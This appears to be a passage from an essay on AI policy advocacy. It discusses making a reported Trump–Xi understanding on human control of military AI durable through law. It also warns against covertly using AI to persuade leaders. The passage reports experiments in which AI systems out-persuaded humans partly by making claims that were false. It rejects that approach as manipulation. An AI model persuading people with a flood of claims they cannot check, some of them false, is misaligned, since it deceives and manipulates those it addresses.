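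Agreements, too, may not outlast the people who make them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The next president could ignore such an understanding without breaking a law or treaty. A treaty would be more binding, but it needs two thirds of the Senate, which means votes from both parties. Federal law is also harder to undo than an executive order, and Congress has sometimes held a president to a policy he disliked, as it did over sanctions on Russia. Advocates who persuade Trump should therefore put some of their effort right away into getting the policy written into law, while he can still sign it.

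The last objection concerns using AI systems to persuade leaders. In experiments, these systems have been more persuasive than skilled humans, largely because they made more claims, some of them false. Someone who used such a system on a head of government or her staff might persuade them by making more claims than they had time to check. That would be manipulation even if the conclusion were correct.

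It would also be reckless, because leaders already suspect the motives of people who warn them about AI. If a minister's staff discovered that a campaign against dangerous AI had secretly used AI to influence the minister, the story would discredit honest advocates for years. A campaigner can use AI without this risk, for example by having it look for the weakest point in her own briefing, then checking the facts herself and making the case in person.
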